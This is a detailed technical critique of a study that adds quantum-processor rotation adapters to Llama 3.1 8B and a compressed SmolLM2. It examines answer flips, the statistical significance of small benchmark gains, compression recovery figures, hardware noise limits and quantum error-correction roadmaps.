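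| HellaSwag | choosing the most sensible continuation of a description | 70.4% | 70.4% |

The researchers describe these scores as within one percentage point of the base model's and don't present them as improvements. The BoolQ gain is about 13 questions out of the usual 3,270. The adapter was also trained on similar questions, since BoolQ's training questions made up 1% of its training text.

MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The gain of 0.2 points is therefore about 28 questions. If the questions are a random sample of all those that the exam could have asked, a score near 69.4% has a standard error of

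$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{14{,}079}} \approx 0.0039,$$

or 0.39 points, about twice the gain. But this figure is too pessimistic for comparing the two models, because they answered the same questions. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the appropriate formula. Let $f$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and $N$ the number of questions. If the models are equally good, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{f/N}$. This would be 0.10 points if $f$ were 1.5%, and 0.19 points if it were 5%. The gain on MMLU would therefore be statistically convincing only if fewer than about 200 answers changed between right and wrong. Aizpurua and colleagues don't report how many did.

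They also name LAMBADA, GSM8K and TriviaQA but give no scores for the Llama adapter on these benchmarks. In LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, and the last sentence alone isn't enough to guess it. GSM8K consists of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Both would have been much better tests of long-range reasoning than a question about planetary rings.

### Why small changes flip answers

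Any small change to a language model will correct some of its answers and make others wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changed answers flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They compressed several models by storing the parameters less precisely, then compared the answers before and after on seven benchmarks. Overall scores moved by no more than two percentage points, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped.

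The steady score seems odd. On a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right, so random changes should do more harm than good.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the margin between a model's two most probable options. This margin tends to be larger when the model is right, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. When they stored Llama 2 70B in an 8-bit format, 3.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 7.2% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has a slightly better than one-in-three chance of becoming right, because the correct option is often the model's second most probable.

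Even rounding can change which word a model chooses when two have similar probabilities, because it means that adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware or software setup, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the answer was different.

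Kübler and colleagues measured flips on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same base model Multiverse used. The table compares their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, to the quantum adapter's result on MMLU.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip instead of eight | 83 | 68 | +0.12 |
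| A different type of chip | 104 | 79 | +0.21 |
| Stored in an 8-bit format (FP8) | 443 | 407 | +0.30 |
| Weights stored in a 4-bit format | 532 | 712 | −1.50 |
| Quantum adapter (on MMLU) | not reported | not reported | +0.2 |

Switching from one type of Nvidia chip to another raised the score as much as the quantum adapter did. The switch also corrected 104 answers, and any two of them would have been as impressive as the examples about planets and genes. The 4-bit version corrected 532 answers, even though it is clearly worse than the original.

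If the adapter flipped answers at the same rate as the change of chip, it would have flipped about 214 of the 14,079 MMLU answers. A net gain of 28 would then mean that it corrected about 121 answers and made about 93 wrong. The actual numbers are probably higher, since a trained rotation disturbs the model more than rounding does.

Flips are also common in other comparisons between similar models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical difference in score. In 145 cases the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models still got different questions right. The adapter's HellaSwag score stayed at 70.4%, but some of the answers could still have flipped.

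Further training has this effect too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains and losses should be counted separately, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also estimate how many answers flip because of guessing. For a four-option test with a score near 69%, their formula gives about 3% of answers in each direction, or some 440 MMLU questions. The formula assumes the model guesses again after training, so it probably overestimates these flips for a change as small as this adapter.

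Researchers who study model updates call the losses negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. According to *MUSCLE* (2024), updates with a small overall gain tend to have more negative flips. Multiverse's adapter brought a very small gain on MMLU, but the researchers behind it show two corrected answers and give no examples of negative flips.

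They could fill this gap. The program that scored MMLU can record the result for every question, so they would only need to compare the two lists and count the differences in each direction.

### Fluency against reasoning

Aizpurua and colleagues report that the version with 192 adapters had the lowest perplexity of all their Llama configurations but did worse than the base model on reasoning benchmarks. They don't name the benchmarks or give the scores, so how much worse it did is unknown.

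The researchers explain the result as a trade-off in which the extra parameters make the model more fluent but disturb the "reasoning circuits" in Meta's original weights. They conclude that adapters belong only in a few carefully chosen places. Their result shows that perplexity can fall while reasoning gets worse, which makes the single adapter's 1.4% improvement weaker evidence of a better model.

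Further training can also cause this kind of loss without rotations. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that it lowered the score of Qwen-2-7B, a model of similar size, from 46.2% to 39.7% on a set of mathematics problems. About 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong, so about 2.6% must have gone from wrong to right. A researcher could therefore have found many corrected answers even though the model's score fell.

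The explanation about reasoning circuits is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it. The training text may be at fault, since only 6% of it was mathematics. The adapters may have undone some of Meta's conversational training. Copying signs could also be the cause, because the 192 adapters repeatedly introduce wrong signs as a token passes through the model.

The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by retraining the 192 adapters, once on text with more mathematics and once with the true signs. If either change restored the reasoning scores, the number of adapters alone wouldn't explain the loss. They can reverse the loss by removing the adapters.

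The single adapter may cause a milder form of the same loss. Of the benchmarks the researchers name, GSM8K would be most likely to reveal it. Dutta and colleagues found that compression flipped 12% to 30% of answers on GSM8K but only 2% to 4% on TriviaQA. Near-identical scores on MMLU, BoolQ and HellaSwag therefore don't show that the adapter leaves the model's arithmetic intact.

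## The experiments on a smaller, compressed model

Aizpurua and colleagues did most of their experiments on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Its layers pass along lists of 576 numbers instead of 4,096, so a typical adapter needs only 144 blocks. Training therefore takes little compute, and the quantum processor can finish a short conversation in under 90 minutes. The researchers could also try larger blocks and put an adapter in front of each of the 210 weight matrices, seven in each of 30 layers.

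The researchers compressed SmolLM2 to 94.8 million parameters before adding any adapters. This made the model's predictions worse, so the adapters had something to improve. The researchers used the uncompressed model as the teacher during training and as the standard for judging how well the adapters restored the predictions.

### Compression with CompactifAI

The researchers compressed the model with CompactifAI, their company's own method. *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing each large weight matrix with a chain of smaller tables that multiply together to give roughly the same matrix. A setting called the bond dimension, $\chi$, controls how much detail the chain keeps. In the paper's example, a 216 × 216 matrix has 46,656 entries, while the chain has $72\chi + 36\chi^2$, which is 4,320 when $\chi = 10$, less than a tenth as many. A short round of retraining,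 called healing, then restores most of the lost accuracy.

Aizpurua and colleagues describe the compression of SmolLM2 in the same terms, but their figures suggest a simpler method. A chain of tables takes in as many numbers as the matrix it replaces. The matrices in the original SmolLM2 take in either 576 or 1,536 numbers, according to the layout in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). The adapters on the compressed model have widths of 384, 576 and 896, and only 576 matches the original matrices.

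These widths are consistent with pruning, which removes whole parts of a model. If compression shortened the lists of 1,536 numbers to 896 in every layer, and removed three of the nine attention heads in 22 layers along with the keys and values they used, the model would have 94.85 million parameters, in line with the reported 94.8 million. The company includes pruning under the CompactifAI name. Its September 2026 announcement, *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, describes pruning a much larger model and then healing it.

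Compression raised SmolLM2's perplexity on WikiText from 24.10 to 35.31. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, perplexity rose from 25.42 to 272.18. The probability the model typically gave the right word fell from about 3.9% to 0.4%.

The researchers don't say whether they healed the compressed model before adding adapters. If they didn't, the adapters were making repairs that CompactifAI normally makes by ordinary retraining. In August 2025, Multiverse Computing (2025) announced SuperFly, a compressed SmolLM2 with 94 million parameters, and said it kept the "conversational fluency" of larger systems. SuperFly may be a healed version of the model used in the experiments, though the company hasn't confirmed a connection.

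### Larger blocks, more parameters

The researchers trained adapters for all 210 matrices at once, with blocks of different sizes, in three passes over the two-billion-token text. The table shows WikiText perplexity without hardware noise for rotations with copied signs, rotations that keep their true signs, and unconstrained matrices of the same size. Only the rotations with copied signs fit the researchers' procedure for the quantum processor.

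| Numbers per block | Qubits | Parameters in the rotations | Copied signs | True signs | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 189,000 | 34.68 | 34.73 | 34.23 |
| 8 | 3 | 442,000 | 34.38 | 34.36 | 33.79 |
| 16 | 4 | 948,000 | 34.01 | 33.91 | 33.25 |
| 32 | 5 | 1.96 million | 33.50 | 33.34 | 32.47 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.98 million | 32.88 | 32.47 | 31.37 |
| 128 | 7 | 8.66 million | 32.14 | 31.47 | 30.15 |
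| 256 | 8 | 20.8 million | 31.25 | 30.25 | 28.83 |
| full width (384 to 896) | 9 to 10 | 39.8 million | 29.94 | 27.97 | 27.07 |

Two-qubit blocks, the size that ran on the quantum processor, lower perplexity from 35.31 to 34.68, recovering 5.6% of the performance lost to compression. Eight-qubit blocks recover 36% and full-width rotations 48%.

Perplexity improves at every step, but each step also roughly doubles the number of parameters. The unconstrained matrices help separate the two effects. Unconstrained blocks of 32 have 4.04 million parameters, about as many as rotations of 64 numbers, and with true signs both score 32.47. Smaller blocks with similar parameter counts also score nearly the same. Over this range, the number of parameters predicts the score well, and it hardly matters whether the matrices are rotations.

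Rotations do better at the top of the range. At full width they score 27.97 with 39.8 million parameters, while unconstrained blocks of 256 score 28.83 with 41.8 million. Part of this advantage may come from wasted parameters in the unconstrained blocks, since 576 isn't a multiple of 256 and the last block in each list is mostly padding.

The unconstrained matrices score better at every block size, so these scores don't support the conclusion by Aizpurua and colleagues that the restriction to rotations acts as a "regulariser", a constraint that helps a model do better on new text. The restriction is still useful because it reduces the number of parameters, with some loss of accuracy.

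Copying the input signs doesn't raise perplexity with blocks of four, which suggests that it does little harm in the Llama adapter. With full-width rotations, it raises perplexity by almost two points, probably because a rotation that mixes hundreds of numbers changes more of their signs. An ordinary computer can keep the true signs, and full-width rotations then recover 65% of the loss instead of 48%, so the best rotations in the study don't need a quantum processor.

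### Trained and random rotations

To check whether the trained rotations mattered, the researchers replaced one of them with other matrices. They used a single adapter in the 9th layer of the compressed model and repeated each random test three times.

| Adapter | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|
| Trained rotation | 34.89 |
| Identity (no change) | 35.27 |
| Random sign changes | 35.27 |
| Random matrix that isn't a rotation | 38.38 |
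| Random rotation | 38.93 |
| Random reordering of the numbers | 41.59 |

The trained rotation improves on the identity by 0.38, while every random mixture does worse than the identity. The frozen matrix behind the adapter depends on certain information being at certain positions in the list, and a random rotation scrambles it. The random matrix that isn't a rotation does slightly less damage than the random rotations, so being a rotation doesn't by itself prevent harm.

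Random sign changes scored exactly the same as the identity in all three repeats, because sign restoration undoes any sign changes that the adapter makes. This row therefore repeats the identity test and adds no evidence.

The compressed model scored 35.21 without an adapter in this experiment, although inserting an identity adapter should not change the score. The researchers also report scores of 35.29 and 35.31 for the compressed model elsewhere. Differences of 0.1 or less may therefore be meaningless, but the gain from the trained rotation is several times larger.

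### The 83% recovery

In the summary at the top of their paper, Aizpurua and colleagues report "83% recovery of compression-induced degradation". This figure comes from LAMBADA, with full-width rotations in front of all 210 matrices. They lowered perplexity from 272.18 to 46.20, a fall of 83%:

$$\frac{272.18 - 46.20}{272.18} \approx 0.83 .$$

A fall in perplexity isn't the same as a recovery, which should compare the improvement with the damage. The researchers use that comparison for WikiText, where it gives 48%. For LAMBADA it gives

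$$\frac{272.18 - 46.20}{272.18 - 25.42} \approx 0.92 .$$

By the formula it uses for WikiText, the paper understates the LAMBADA result. But perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a modest drop in loss can greatly reduce a very high perplexity. Measured by average loss in nats, the adapters undid 75% of the damage on LAMBADA and 43% on WikiText.

The same model recovered much less on two question-answering benchmarks. TriviaQA, one of these, tests general knowledge.

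| Test | Original | Compressed | With full-width rotations | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA perplexity | 25.42 | 272.18 | 46.20 | 92% |
| WikiText perplexity | 24.10 | 35.29 | 29.94 | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 43.0% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 11.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 19% |
| BoolQ | 43.0% | 48.7% | 51.8% | no loss |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 22.9% | 23.3% | almost no loss |

The last two rows provide little evidence about recovery. All three versions score at chance level on MMLU, where random guessing on the four-option questions would score 25%. On BoolQ, compression raised the score, but always answering "yes" would score higher than any of these models.

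The repair also cancelled the memory savings from compression. Compression removed about 40 million parameters, and the full-width rotations added 39.8 million. The repaired model is about as large as the original and predicts text less well.

The researchers did not use a quantum processor for this result. A rotation of 576 numbers needs ten qubits, and in their simulations today's error rates ruin the predictions once blocks reach three qubits. But Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multiverse Computing Recovers 83% of Compression Loss With Quantum Blocks* credits the recovery to "integrating quantum processing units" and links it to Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers never compressed. Multiverse Computing's own summary mentions neither SmolLM2 nor the 83% figure.

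### Repairing compressed models with ordinary adapters

Engineers already use classical adapters for this kind of repair. Apple's report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes "quality recovery adapters", which are LoRA adapters trained on top of compressed models.

Such repairs can be quick. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026), pruning half of Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity to 920.56, which made it useless. About two minutes of LoRA training brought the perplexity down to 24.27. That is a 97% fall, calculated the same way as Multiverse's 83%, so a large percentage fall from a very high perplexity is not unusual. The percentages don't show which adapter is better, because the two experiments used different models, damage and tests. A teacher model made little difference to the LoRA repairs, and two of the models did better without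 one.

An apparent repair may also be partly adaptation to the training text. *No Free Swap* (2026) controlled for this by also training the same LoRA adapter on the undamaged model, whose perplexity fell from 23.5 to 17.3. After allowing for this effect, the researchers found that LoRA recovered 60% of the loss from removing one layer and 48% of the loss from removing three.

The size of the effect depends on the training text. The adapters in *No Free Swap* were trained on WikiText-2 itself, whereas *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* reports no measurable gain from training LoRA on undamaged models. Multiverse's mixture falls somewhere between these cases. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), SmolLM2 had already been trained on several of the same collections, including FineWeb-Edu and FineMath. But the sources that paper lists for the 135-million-parameter version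 don't include English Wikipedia, which makes up 22% of Multiverse's mixture.

Aizpurua and colleagues could measure how much the 210 adapters tune the model to encyclopedia articles by training the same adapters on the uncompressed SmolLM2. If its WikiText perplexity fell well below 24.10, part of the 48% recovery would be due to that tuning.

### Conversations on the quantum processor

For the hardware runs, the researchers used a much smaller version with one adapter of 144 two-qubit blocks, or 864 parameters. Each token took three circuits. With adapters in front of all 210 matrices, each token would need about 640 circuits of 64 blocks each, which would take around two hours at the speed of the Llama run.

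They present four exchanges in which the compressed model failed and the model with the hardware adapter gave an answer they count as correct.

| Question | Original SmolLM2 | Compressed | With the adapter on the quantum processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 6 | "54 × 6 = 312" | "6 × 6 = 36" | 54 |
| 2 + 2 | correct | rambles without reaching 4 | 4 |
| 2 + 9 | correct | "2 + 3 = 5" | 11 |
| Largest organ | correct | the heart | the liver |

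Only the first answer improves on the original model. The last is doubtful because the largest human organ is the skin, though the researchers may have meant the largest internal organ, which is the liver.

The researchers put a separate set of six questions to the model with 210 adapters, which they simulated on ordinary computers. It correctly answered 2 + 2, 7 × 6, 7 × 4, 13 + 6, 22 − 14 and the square root of 169. They report that the original and compressed models both failed all six. The paper's opening summary describes these results as "correct answers to questions that both classical baselines fail", but they are not evidence about the quantum processor.

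The original SmolLM2 answers 2 + 2 correctly in the hardware set, but in the simulated set it "rambles, never says 4". Different wording or random sampling could explain this, but then the other failures could be equally accidental. SmolLM2 is very weak at arithmetic even before compression, scoring 1.4% on the GSM8K word problems according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* page. Small changes to the model may therefore easily turn a wrong sum into a right one or the reverse.

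The training text, which included conversations, instructions and some mathematics, could also explain many of the gains. The original model seems to be the base version, which Hugging Face hadn't trained to hold conversations. It rambled when asked for 2 + 2 and never worked out the square root of 169, and training on questions and answers would help with both. Other failures, such as 13 + 6 = 29, are miscalculations, which more mathematical text might help reduce. The teacher is a less likely source of the gains because it also got these questions wrong.

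To separate these explanations, the researchers could train a LoRA of similar size on the same text, then test every version of the model several times on all the sums and products of numbers up to 12.

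## Hardware noise and the two-qubit limit

The quantum processor's own errors, which more shots can't remove, are of three kinds. Aizpurua and colleagues list typical figures for ibm_basquecountry:

- **Gate errors.** A gate changes the amplitudes slightly differently from how it should. The error rate is 0.0245% for an SX gate, which acts on one qubit, and 0.178% for a CZ gate, which acts on two. Roughly one SX gate in 4,000 and one CZ gate in 560 goes wrong.
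- **Readout errors.** The measurement reports 0 for a qubit that was in state 1, or the reverse. This happens about 0.68% of the time.
- **Loss of coherence.** A qubit gradually loses its state even if nothing acts on it. IBM lists two times for this. The relaxation time, T1, describes how quickly a 1 decays to a 0, and is about 252 microseconds here. The dephasing time, T2, describes how quickly the relative signs of the amplitudes become random, and is about 182 microseconds.

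With a T1 of 252 microseconds, a qubit in state 1 has about a 0.4% chance of decaying in any one microsecond. The gates in a two-qubit circuit take less than a microsecond in total, so loss of coherence causes little error. The measured gate error rates already include errors from coherence lost during the gates.

### Adding up the errors

A circuit works perfectly only if every gate does. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates for SX and CZ gates, and the circuit has $n_1$ and $n_2$ of them, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

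$$\lambda = 1 - (1-p_1)^{n_1}(1-p_2)^{n_2}.$$

For their noise study, the researchers assume that a two-qubit block takes 20 SX and 4 CZ gates, and a three-qubit block 188 and 45. The formula gives

$$\lambda_{\text{2 qubits}} = 1 - 0.999755^{20} \times 0.99822^{4} \approx 0.012,$$
$$\lambda_{\text{3 qubits}} = 1 - 0.999755^{188} \times 0.99822^{45} \approx 0.119.$$

These match the reported 1.2% and 11.9%. The circuit that ran for Llama was a little shorter, with 12 SX and 3 CZ gates, so its total is about 0.8%.

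The researchers write that CZ gates cause 59% of the error at two qubits, but that figure counts only gate errors. Two readouts, each with a 0.68% error rate, add 1.4%, more than all the gates together.

To see what such errors do to the adapter's output, suppose that an error makes all the readings equally likely, which is called depolarizing noise. A reading with probability $p$ in a block of $n$ qubits then turns up with probability

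$$p' = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{2^n}.$$

An error of 1.2% hardly changes the example group from earlier. Its largest number becomes 2.735 instead of 2.743, and its smallest becomes 1.016 instead of 1.

Noise distorts numbers near zero more, because the ordinary computer takes the square root of each frequency. A number that should be exactly zero comes out at 5.5% of the group's length with two qubits, 12% with three and 18% with four. With four qubits, that error is nearly as large as a typical number, which is 25% of the group's length. If $\lambda$ reaches 100%, every output in the group has the same size, and the group keeps only its length and the signs copied from the input.

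### The effect on Llama

The researchers simulated gate errors, readout errors and a limited number of shots on an ordinary computer. This simulated noise raised the Llama adapter's perplexity from 8.752 to 8.759, which cancels about 6% of its improvement over the base model.

The simulation may be too optimistic, because it uses error rates for typical gates, while the packed circuits run 64 pairs of qubits at once. Gates that run at the same time can disturb one another, and some of the 64 pairs will have higher error rates than typical. IBM therefore also publishes an error per layered gate, measured along a chain of 100 qubits (*Updates to our quality and speed metrics*, 2023). On IBM's list of machines, which doesn't include ibm_basquecountry, the layered error for seven Heron processors was 1.5 to 3.5 times the typical two-qubit error.

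Tripling the CZ error would raise the total gate error for a Llama block from 0.8% to about 1.9%. Even if noise did several times more harm than it did in simulation, most of the improvement would remain, so noise probably isn't a serious problem for this one adapter.

The researchers checked their simulator against FakeFez, IBM's software model of another Heron processor. The two gave very similar outputs, with a cosine similarity of 0.9984, where 1 means the outputs point in exactly the same direction. This check compares two simulations, so it doesn't measure the errors on the real machine. Comparing the Llama run's measurements for about 85,000 small circuits with the exact results would show how large those errors were, but the researchers don't report such a comparison.

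### Why larger blocks fail

A rotation of four numbers has six free parameters, a rotation of eight has 28, and a rotation of 16 has 120. For larger blocks, each extra qubit roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Each gate has only a few adjustable settings, so a circuit that can produce any rotation exactly needs more gates as the block grows.

This table gives the gate counts and simulated WikiText perplexity for the compressed SmolLM2 with 210 adapters. Without noise, all these versions score between 31 and 35, and larger blocks do better.

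| Qubits per block | SX gates | CZ gates | Total gate error | Perplexity with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 1.2% | 45.50 |
| 3 | 188 | 45 | 11.9% | 1,189 |
| 4 | 992 | 273 | 51.8% | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 4,526 | 1,331 | 96.9% | 49 million |
| 6 | 18,708 | 5,534 | nearly 100% | 48 million |
| 7 | 75,804 | 22,396 | nearly 100% | 57 million |
| 8 | 306,846 | 91,000 | nearly 100% | 82 million |

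The number of CZ gates rises elevenfold from two qubits to three, sixfold from three to four, and about fourfold at the last step in the table. The first increase is probably the largest because programmers know the shortest circuits for two qubits, while compilers use general recipes for larger blocks. The limited connections between the chip's qubits also add gates.

At three qubits the model no longer produces coherent language, and at four it does about as badly as random guessing. SmolLM2 chooses among roughly 49,000 tokens, and a word of WikiText takes somewhat more than one token on average, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a per-word perplexity between one million and ten million. The scores at five qubits and above are worse than that, which means the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

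Llama might tolerate larger blocks better than SmolLM2 because it has only one adapter, while errors in SmolLM2 pass through 210. The researchers report no noise simulation of Llama with larger blocks or with adapters at 192 sites.

### Two different scores for two qubits

The paper gives conflicting results for SmolLM2 with two-qubit blocks. According to the text, noise raises perplexity by only 0.02, from 34.68 to 34.92, but the difference is actually 0.24. The methods section repeats this error. The table gives 45.50 for the same model.

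The compressed model scores 35.31 without adapters. If the correct score with adapters on noisy hardware is 34.92, the adapters keep 62% of their benefit, but if it is 45.50, they make the model much worse.

The number of shots could explain the gap. The score in the table used 1,024 shots, and the researchers don't say how many the other score used. In their test with nine adapters, sampling at 1,024 shots raised the average loss by 0.022 nats. If the increase is proportional to the number of adapters, 210 adapters would raise the loss by 0.51 nats, and perplexity would rise from 34.68 to about 58. However, the 1,024-shot score in that test looks high compared with the rest of the series, and extrapolating from the 2,048-shot score instead gives a perplexity of about 43. The table's 45.50 falls between these estimates, so sampling error could account for nearly all of the increase.

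The same estimate gives nearly 36 for 8,192 shots, the number used on the real processor. The 34.92 figure therefore probably comes from a simulation with more shots or no sampling error. If the estimate is right, running all 210 adapters on the processor at 8,192 shots would cancel their whole benefit, even with small gate errors. A simulation at a stated number of shots would settle the question.

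Most of the rise in perplexity to 1,189 at three qubits must come from gate and readout errors. Three qubits have eight possible readings, compared with four for two qubits, so they need more shots for the same accuracy. But even if sampling error caused all the extra loss at two qubits, its effect at three would raise perplexity only to about 65.

### "Phase transition"

Aizpurua and colleagues call the jump between two and three qubits "a sharp phase transition". In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in behavior when a quantity crosses a threshold, as when water freezes at 0 °C. Temperature can vary continuously, so an experimenter can approach the threshold and see how sudden the change is.

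Blocks come only in whole numbers of qubits. Going from two qubits to three raises the number of CZ gates from 4 to 45 and the total gate error tenfold, so a large drop in quality is unsurprising and doesn't require a threshold to explain it.

The change also looks smaller in average loss than in perplexity. Noise adds 3.5 nats to the loss at three qubits and 11.1 at four, an increase by a factor of about 3.2, while the gate error grows by a factor of 4.4. From two qubits to three, the added loss may grow faster than the gate error, but how much faster depends on which two-qubit score is correct.

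The researchers could test for a real transition by keeping the block size fixed and varying the simulated error rate in small steps. If perplexity stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply at a particular rate, the term "transition" would be justified. Their current results show that exact three-qubit circuits are too long for today's error rates.

### Shorter circuits and corrected counts

One way past the limit is approximate compilation, which searches for a shorter circuit that comes close to the desired rotation. For example, if it could replace the 45 CZ and 188 SX gates of a three-qubit block with 10 CZ and 40 SX gates, the total gate error would fall from 11.9% to 2.7%. The rotation would be slightly wrong, but the reduction in noise might more than make up for it.

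Aizpurua and colleagues consider this the natural next step and expect it to reach three or four qubits on near-term machines. They haven't yet reported compiling or running such a circuit. They did study their full-width rotations for SmolLM2, which would need nine or ten qubits. To see how strongly each rotation ties one part of the qubits to the rest, they measured its operator entanglement, which averaged only 5% to 8% of the value for a random rotation. That suggests the trained rotations have some structure that a compiler could exploit. They still aren't simple, because describing one across a typical division of the qubits took between 84 and 201 separate terms on average, depending on its size.

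Small rotations partly explain the low entanglement. The trained Llama adapter is so close to the identity that an empty circuit would look like a good approximation, but it would remove the adapter's entire benefit. A useful test would have to measure how much of the improvement in perplexity the shorter circuit keeps.

An ordinary computer can also correct the counts afterwards, which is a simple form of error mitigation. If the noise really makes all readings equally likely, and $\lambda$ is known, the computer can recover the true probability:

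$$p = \frac{p' - \lambda/2^n}{1-\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1-\lambda$ also magnifies the sampling error, so the processor needs about $1/(1-\lambda)^2$ times as many shots: 1.3 times as many for three qubits, 4.3 for four and roughly 1,000 for five. The correction would work less well on the actual machine, where noise is less regular because a qubit decays from 1 to 0 more readily than the reverse. But the researchers describe no mitigation, and a correction like this might make three-qubit blocks usable without shorter circuits.

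Mitigation also helps explain why 45 gates are too many here when IBM reports accurate results from its Nighthawk r2 processor on circuits with more than 7,500. IBM was estimating averages of measured quantities, and researchers commonly use extra runs and calculations to remove much of the error from such averages. In the SmolLM2 simulations, each adapter passes its uncorrected errors to the next.

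### Better processors

IBM would have to make its gates about ten times more accurate to run exact three-qubit blocks with the same total gate error as two-qubit blocks. The gates would have to be 60 times more accurate for four-qubit blocks and about 20,000 times more accurate for eight-qubit blocks.

Progress on this scale isn't close. The best Heron on IBM's list, ibm_boston, had a typical two-qubit error of 0.119%, a third lower than ibm_basquecountry's. At that rate, the errors from the 45 CZ gates in a three-qubit block would still add up to about 5%.

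The main improvement in Nighthawk r2, which IBM introduced in late summer 2026, is speed, which comes from faster qubit resets. IBM describes its gate accuracy as "Heron-class". IBM lists a layered error of 0.65% for a Nighthawk called ibm_chicago, worse than six of the seven Herons. The extra speed would allow more shots in the same time, which would reduce sampling error and help with error mitigation.

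The Nighthawk's qubits are also connected to more neighbors, in a square grid. IBM said this allows circuits about 30% more complex than before, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Announces Nighthawk And Latest Heron Are Now Available*. The grid should save some gates in blocks of three or more qubits, but a saving of that size would fall far short of the tenfold reduction in error that three-qubit blocks need.

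On 11 November, IBM (2026) announced a successor, Nighthawk r3, designed to run 10,000 operations on 520 qubits. The company plans to link two Nighthawk r3s in 2027. IBM's *How to measure the performance of a quantum computer* explains that such operation counts refer to two-qubit operations, which cause most of the difficulty on current machines.

### Error correction and the plan for 2029

Quantum error correction can reduce errors far more than better gates alone. It spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures whether they still agree. These checks reveal errors without revealing the amplitudes. An ordinary computer decodes the results, meaning it works out what went wrong, fast enough to keep up with the processor. A machine that can run long calculations this way is called fault-tolerant.

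IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first large-scale fault-tolerant quantum computer, in 2029. According to IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing*, Starling will run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits.

IBM has built several of the parts. In November 2025 it reported that it could decode errors in less than 480 nanoseconds, a year ahead of schedule, according to The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reveals New Quantum Processors, Software and Algorithm Advances* (2025). In August 2026 it joined two cooling modules into a single cold space designed to hold hundreds of connected chips, but it had not yet installed Nighthawk processors in them (IBM, 2026).

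On 7 October, IBM (2026) repeated the 2029 date when it entered the third stage of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The program tests whether anyone can, by 2033, build a fault-tolerant computer worth more than it costs. DARPA assessed IBM's plans in the earlier stages, and independent experts will now test IBM's hardware. In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, the technology analyst Vellante (2026) sees progress but considers an effect on industry still years away.

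If Starling works as planned, noise will no longer limit the adapter to two qubits. An exact eight-qubit block takes about 400,000 gates, well below Starling's planned limit of 100 million. The real count would be higher, because error-corrected machines have to build a turn by an arbitrary angle from a sequence of fixed gates, including the resource-intensive T gate. A single accurate turn typically takes dozens of T gates. Blocks of eight or even ten qubits should still fit. But a rotation of all 4,096 numbers in Llama's list has about 8.4 million free parameters, and a circuit built this way needs at least one adjustable turn for each. Even at 12 T gates per turn, a single shot would use all 100 million gates.

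## The argument that larger quantum computers will help more

Error correction would allow larger blocks, but these would be worthwhile only if a quantum computer handled them better than an ordinary one. Aizpurua and colleagues state that an ordinary computer can simulate their two-qubit circuits. They present the hardware run as a demonstration of feasibility and don't claim that their quantum computer handles the blocks better today.

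Their case for larger machines is about memory. A program that describes a rotation of $2^n$ numbers with the Cayley transform has to store

$$\frac{2^n(2^n-1)}{2}$$

parameters. A quantum circuit with $D$ layers of gates on $n$ qubits has only about $nD$ adjustable angles. In the researchers' example, a circuit of 200 layers on 10 qubits has about 2,000 angles and rotates a list of 1,024 amplitudes. The Cayley transform for a list of that length has 523,776 parameters, 262 times as many.

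The researchers accept that an ordinary computer can apply any such rotation. They expect the benefit to come from the compact description, which they compare to a tensor network's use of small tables to describe a large matrix. They also note that the perplexity of the compressed SmolLM2 kept falling as the blocks got larger, and they expect the benefit to grow with the width of the model.

They compare their experiment to one from 2001, in which a small quantum computer factored 15 using Shor's algorithm. The arithmetic was trivial, but the experiment showed that the method could work on a real machine. But mathematicians already knew then that Shor's algorithm would factor large numbers far faster than any known classical method. No comparable theory supports the adapter, so the argument that it will help more on larger machines rests only on the parameter count.

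### What 2,000 angles can reach

The Cayley transform's 523,776 parameters can produce almost every rotation of 1,024 numbers. A circuit with 2,000 angles misses nearly all of them, because the rotations it can produce form a set with at most 2,000 dimensions inside a space that has 523,776. Similarly, it takes three angles to reach every orientation of a ball, so a machine that turns the ball with a single dial can reach only one loop of orientations, however finely someone sets the dial.

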